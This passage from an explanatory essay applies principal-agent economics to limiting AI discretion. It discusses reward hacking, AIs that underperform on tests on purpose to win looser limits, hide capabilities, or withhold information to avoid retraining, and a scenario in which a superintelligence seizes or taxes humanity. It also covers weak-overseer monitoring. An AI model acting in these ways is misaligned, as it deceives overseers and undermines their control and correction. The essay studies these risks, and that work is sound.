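| Starting point | 1 | 0.2 | 40% | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| Knowledge doubles, bias stays the same | 2 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.333 | 0.035 |
| Both double | 2 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.333 | 0.117 |
| Knowledge doubles, bias quadruples | 2 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.333 | 0.299 |

The AI should get more discretion if only its knowledge grows. If its bias grows in proportion to its knowledge, the restricted share stays at 40%. The principal then gains four times as much from delegating as before, but the remaining loss is also four times as large. If the bias grows faster than the knowledge, delegating soon becomes little better than ignoring the AI.

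A fixed bias can describe a manager who likes a little more equipment than her branch needs, but it poorly describes an AI that maximises a score which omits something its designers care about. Such an AI stops only when it has no way left to raise the score, and a more capable AI finds more ways. Its bias therefore grows with its capability, but not necessarily at the same rate as its knowledge.

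Developers see a version of this when they train a language model to score well with a second model that predicts which answers people will like. As the predicted score rises, the answers can first improve and then get worse, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the risk from such gaming grows as models become more capable, and giving them more autonomy amplifies that risk.

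Some errors of capable models, however, have no consistent direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separated models' consistent errors from those that vary between attempts, and found that the effect of model size on the balance between the two depended on the experiment. An AI that errs in either direction resembles the politician in Laussel and Long's model, so it needs a floor as well as a cap. Its cap can be higher than that for an AI with a consistent upward bias of the same size.

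If bias rises with capability, Bergemann and colleagues recommend the same limit for every AI, because capable ones could otherwise do badly in tests on purpose to get a looser limit. In their model, capability is the highest action the AI can take. Suppose capability is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, and bias rises with it from 0.1 to 0.3. The principal would like to cap the most capable AI at 0.7 but leave an AI with a capability of 0.78 unrestricted. By their formula, the best single cap is about 0.75.

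### When the objective leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out when this kind of bias becomes ruinous. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The AI keeps raising the attributes in its objective, taking resources from the others whenever that helps.

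One of their examples is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the AI's objective includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. As the AI shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5. It then falls back to 16 when revenue and engagement reach 7 and the other two drop to 1. If no attribute can go below zero, the total ends at about 14.

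Without such a floor, the damage can be unlimited. Suppose the AI can trade well-being for revenue, one unit at a time. The first unit of revenue gained is worth 8 to the principal, and each further unit is worth half as much as the last. The first unit of well-being lost is worth 1, and each further unit is worth twice as much as the last. After two trades, the principal is 9 better off. After four, the net gain is zero, and after ten the principal is about 1,007 worse off.

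Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the principal's payoff eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, some attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. The result holds whichever attributes the designers leave out and however the AI goes about its task.

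In the trading example, an AI too weak to shift more than two units needs no limit, while every stronger AI needs a cap at two. The best cap doesn't rise with capability, because a stronger AI knows nothing more about what the principal wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes, under conditions they regard as natural. They imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle even to get a code change accepted, so it could do little harm. An extremely competent agent could produce high-scoring outcomes that the operators would hate, and ruling these out in advance would take an impractical amount of information. Restricting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable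 results.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider too narrow a class of objectives. An objective might include everything people care about but simplify it. Cross and colleagues find that such objectives can be catastrophic too. In their simplest example, an AI controls two railway switches. People value three of the four settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. The AI agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1. In a standard model of optimisation, where k measures the AI's power, the average value to people falls from 0.50 when k is 0 to 0.26 when k is 10 and almost nothing when k is 50.

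This proves that a disastrous objective could pass a test that tolerates one disagreement in four, but not that training is likely to produce such an objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that stronger optimisation doesn't always make results worse. Whether it does depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit how hard an AI optimises, such as a quantiliser, which picks at random from the options it ranks highest. Suppose a larger junction had 1,024 settings and the AI overvalued only the one that causes a collision. A full optimiser would always choose that setting, while a quantiliser picking from its top ten would choose it one time in ten. This is a large improvement, but the risk of a collision is still too high for any railway to accept.

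### Holding things fixed, or changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to stop the AI from changing any attribute outside its objective, which impact penalties are meant to approximate. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but there may be no gains available. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the sum of the platform's revenue and engagement is already as high as it can be, so the AI would leave the total at 16.

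The second remedy is to update the objective as the AI works, so that it always contains the attributes whose improvement matters most relative to the resources it takes. On the platform, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5. The designers should then switch the AI off. If the AI has taken equally from diversity and well-being, the total at that point is 20, the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can always reach the best possible state by using both remedies together.

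Updating works only if the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it might waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once. The speed condition becomes harder to meet as AI gets faster, which is a reason to limit how quickly a capable AI may act as well as how much discretion it has.

### Are cleverer agents worse agents?

The economist Robin Hanson sees no sign of such disasters in the large literature on principals and agents. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) responds to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described AIs pursuing easily measured goals until people gradually lose control. Hanson expects the gains and losses from delegation to grow roughly together, as they do in the standard example when the agent's bias grows as fast as its knowledge. Economists have found that delegation is harder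 when agents can hide more or coordinate more easily, but not that it is harder when they are smarter. Most of their models already assume a perfectly rational agent, and the losses in those models are modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse with more capable advisers, and thinks those who expect AI to be radically different should have to show why.

Stuart Armstrong replied with examples of monarchs who did do worse. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, a ten-year-old king lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Armstrong (2019) argues that economists seldom meet such cases because they study settings where institutions punish gross abuse. Hanson's conclusion would apply to AI only if institutions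 or rivals could also punish AI.

These examples can't settle the question. As a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out, they don't show whether child rulers lost their thrones more often than adult ones. Another commenter distinguished the average agent from the worst. If each of 1,000 powerful AIs independently had a 0.1% chance of catastrophically betraying its principal, the chance of at least one such betrayal would be 63%.

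The economic models give Hanson less support than he suggests, because most of them don't vary intelligence. In the delegation model, making the agent cleverer would change nothing, since she already knows the state and can't invent an action outside the delegation set. Economists have rarely modelled principals who understand the situation less well than their agents, and small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its conclusions. The field studies didn't vary the agents' general ability either. Christiano's scenario also doesn't require unusually large losses on each task, because AIs could use ordinary gains to build up influence and do the damage later, outside any task they were given.

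In some newer models, the principal understands less about the situation. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a principal is unaware of some types of agent. If she is unaware only of those who can do the job more cheaply, no agent tells her that they exist. In *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026), an agent uses its past actions to influence what the principal believes it can do, without the principal noticing. A very capable AI could have similar reasons to keep people's expectations of it low.

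Bergemann and colleagues study a weak overseer of a strong AI. The overseer can't see the state, but it can detect the AI's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The overseer may also be biased. The designers draw up several reward schemes, each of which cancels a particular bias, and the overseer only picks one. The right scheme leads the AI to take the ideal action in every state, but a wrong one sometimes leads it to take an absurd action, such as 1.8 or −0.8 when sensible actions run from 0 to 1. The overseer would strongly dislike that result, so it has no reason to misreport the AI's bias.

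In theory, people then get perfect results even though both the AI and the overseer are biased. But an honest mistake can cause the same problem. If the overseer underestimates the bias by 0.05, the AI chooses 1.8 in 5% of states, for an expected loss of 0.036. A plain cap on an AI with a bias of 0.2 would have a smaller expected loss of 0.029.

### If nobody can enforce the limits

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that self-interest might restrain even an AI too strong for any institution to punish. Suppose the AI could either seize everything people have, worth 100, and then take the 10 a year they would still produce, or tax them at 40 a year indefinitely. It does better by taxing them if it values a gain next year at more than two thirds of the same gain this year. In Thompson's account, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the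 AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is short-sighted.

This is only partly reassuring, because the people in this example no longer set any limits on the AI. The argument also depends on the AI needing what people make. If it could use their land and energy to produce more than 40 a year itself, it would gain by seizing everything, however patient it was. Thompson expects the AI to still benefit from keeping people productive, because its own time would be more valuable elsewhere. Their work would then have some value, but perhaps less than the resources they live on.

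Markets may provide a milder restraint. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents but can't enforce how the agents use it. The agents care partly about profit and partly about a score that is useless to the firm, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. When they divert capacity to the score, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Useful AI work then becomes more profitable at the margin, which gives the agents a reason to do more of it.

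Pinter assumes that diversion also raises the risk of a loss across the whole economy. This risk makes useful work less rewarding, which encourages more diversion, and the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked AI models for plausible numbers, and the resulting rough estimates point to the low level for now. But each firm ignores the risk it creates for others, so a limit that suits one owner may be too loose for everyone else.

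### What human agents bring with them

People rely on more than written limits. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares an AI's reward to an employment contract, which always has gaps because nobody can foresee everything and some terms are too costly to write or enforce. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. A person whose contract pays by the box would walk round the vase.

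She knows she might have to pay for the vase or lose future work, and she would feel guilty about breaking it. She can also tell when the usual rule doesn't apply, such as when the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that alignment will require AI that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that against taking them. Today's language models have learned a lot about such norms from human writing, but a model that can describe a norm may still give it too little weight when choosing what to do.

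The branch manager's written limit lets her spend $80,000 on equipment, but she knows not to buy it from her brother at twice the price, so her real delegation set is smaller than the written one. An AI that gives no weight to unwritten rules would have more discretion than she does under the same written limit. A company that copies an employee's permissions to an AI may therefore be loosening them.

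Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also expect an AI to neglect tasks that are hard to measure, as employees do when their pay depends on a task that is easy to measure. This is another argument against maximizing a measurable score.

### Where the assumptions fail

The delegation model takes the agent's preferences as given, but developers can retrain an AI. If they reduce its bias, they can loosen the limits. But retraining may also make the bias harder to predict. If it replaces a known bias of 0.3 with one that is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average bias falls to 0.2, but the best cap rises only from 0.70 to 0.72. If the bias were known to be 0.2, the best cap would be 0.80. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a strategic AI might withhold information to avoid retraining. Developers should loosen a limit when they have good evidence about the new bias. Until then, retraining may even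 be a reason to tighten it.

Committing to a limit looks easier with AI than with people, because software can apply the limit a million times without exception. A principal who cannot commit can get only vague advice from a biased AI. But a promise never to interfere would rule out Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, which requires people to change the objective when they see what it is leading to.

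The principal can avoid this conflict by promising less. If a purchasing AI spends $50,000 within its limit, its owner should let the order stand, even if the owner learns from it that the branch needed only $30,000. But if the AI buys from a company it set up, the owner has learned something new about the AI and should cut the limit.

Head office can check a manager's spending in the accounts, but an AI's owner may be unable to tell what the AI's actions will do, even with a complete record of them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work for agents that make decisions people can't interpret, at a speed and scale they can't match. In that case, the owner can't enforce a rule such as "do nothing that harms customers" and has to limit something it can check, such as which accounts the AI may use. These limits are cruder and tighter, so they block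 some harmless actions too.

The assumption that harm rises smoothly with the action matters most when the stakes are high. In the standard example, an action that is 0.1 too high gives the principal a loss of only 0.01. But an AI selling a bank's assets might do no harm until one more sale starts a panic. Suppose that crossing some threshold adds D to the principal's loss, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The chance of crossing it then equals the action, and the best cap falls from 1 − b to 1 − b − D.

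With a bias of 0.2, an extra loss of 0.1 lowers the best cap from 0.8 to 0.7. If the extra loss is 0.6, about seven times what the principal would lose by ignoring the AI in the original example, discretion has no value and the principal should fix the action at 0.2. If the extra loss is 1 or more, the best action is zero, and the principal loses 0.333 from doing too little.

If the threshold for a panic stays fixed, the principal can use experience to restore some of the AI's discretion. Once an action of 0.5 has caused no panic, the principal knows that every action up to 0.5 is safe. Letting the AI choose freely in that range reduces the loss from 0.333 to 0.056, however bad a panic would be.
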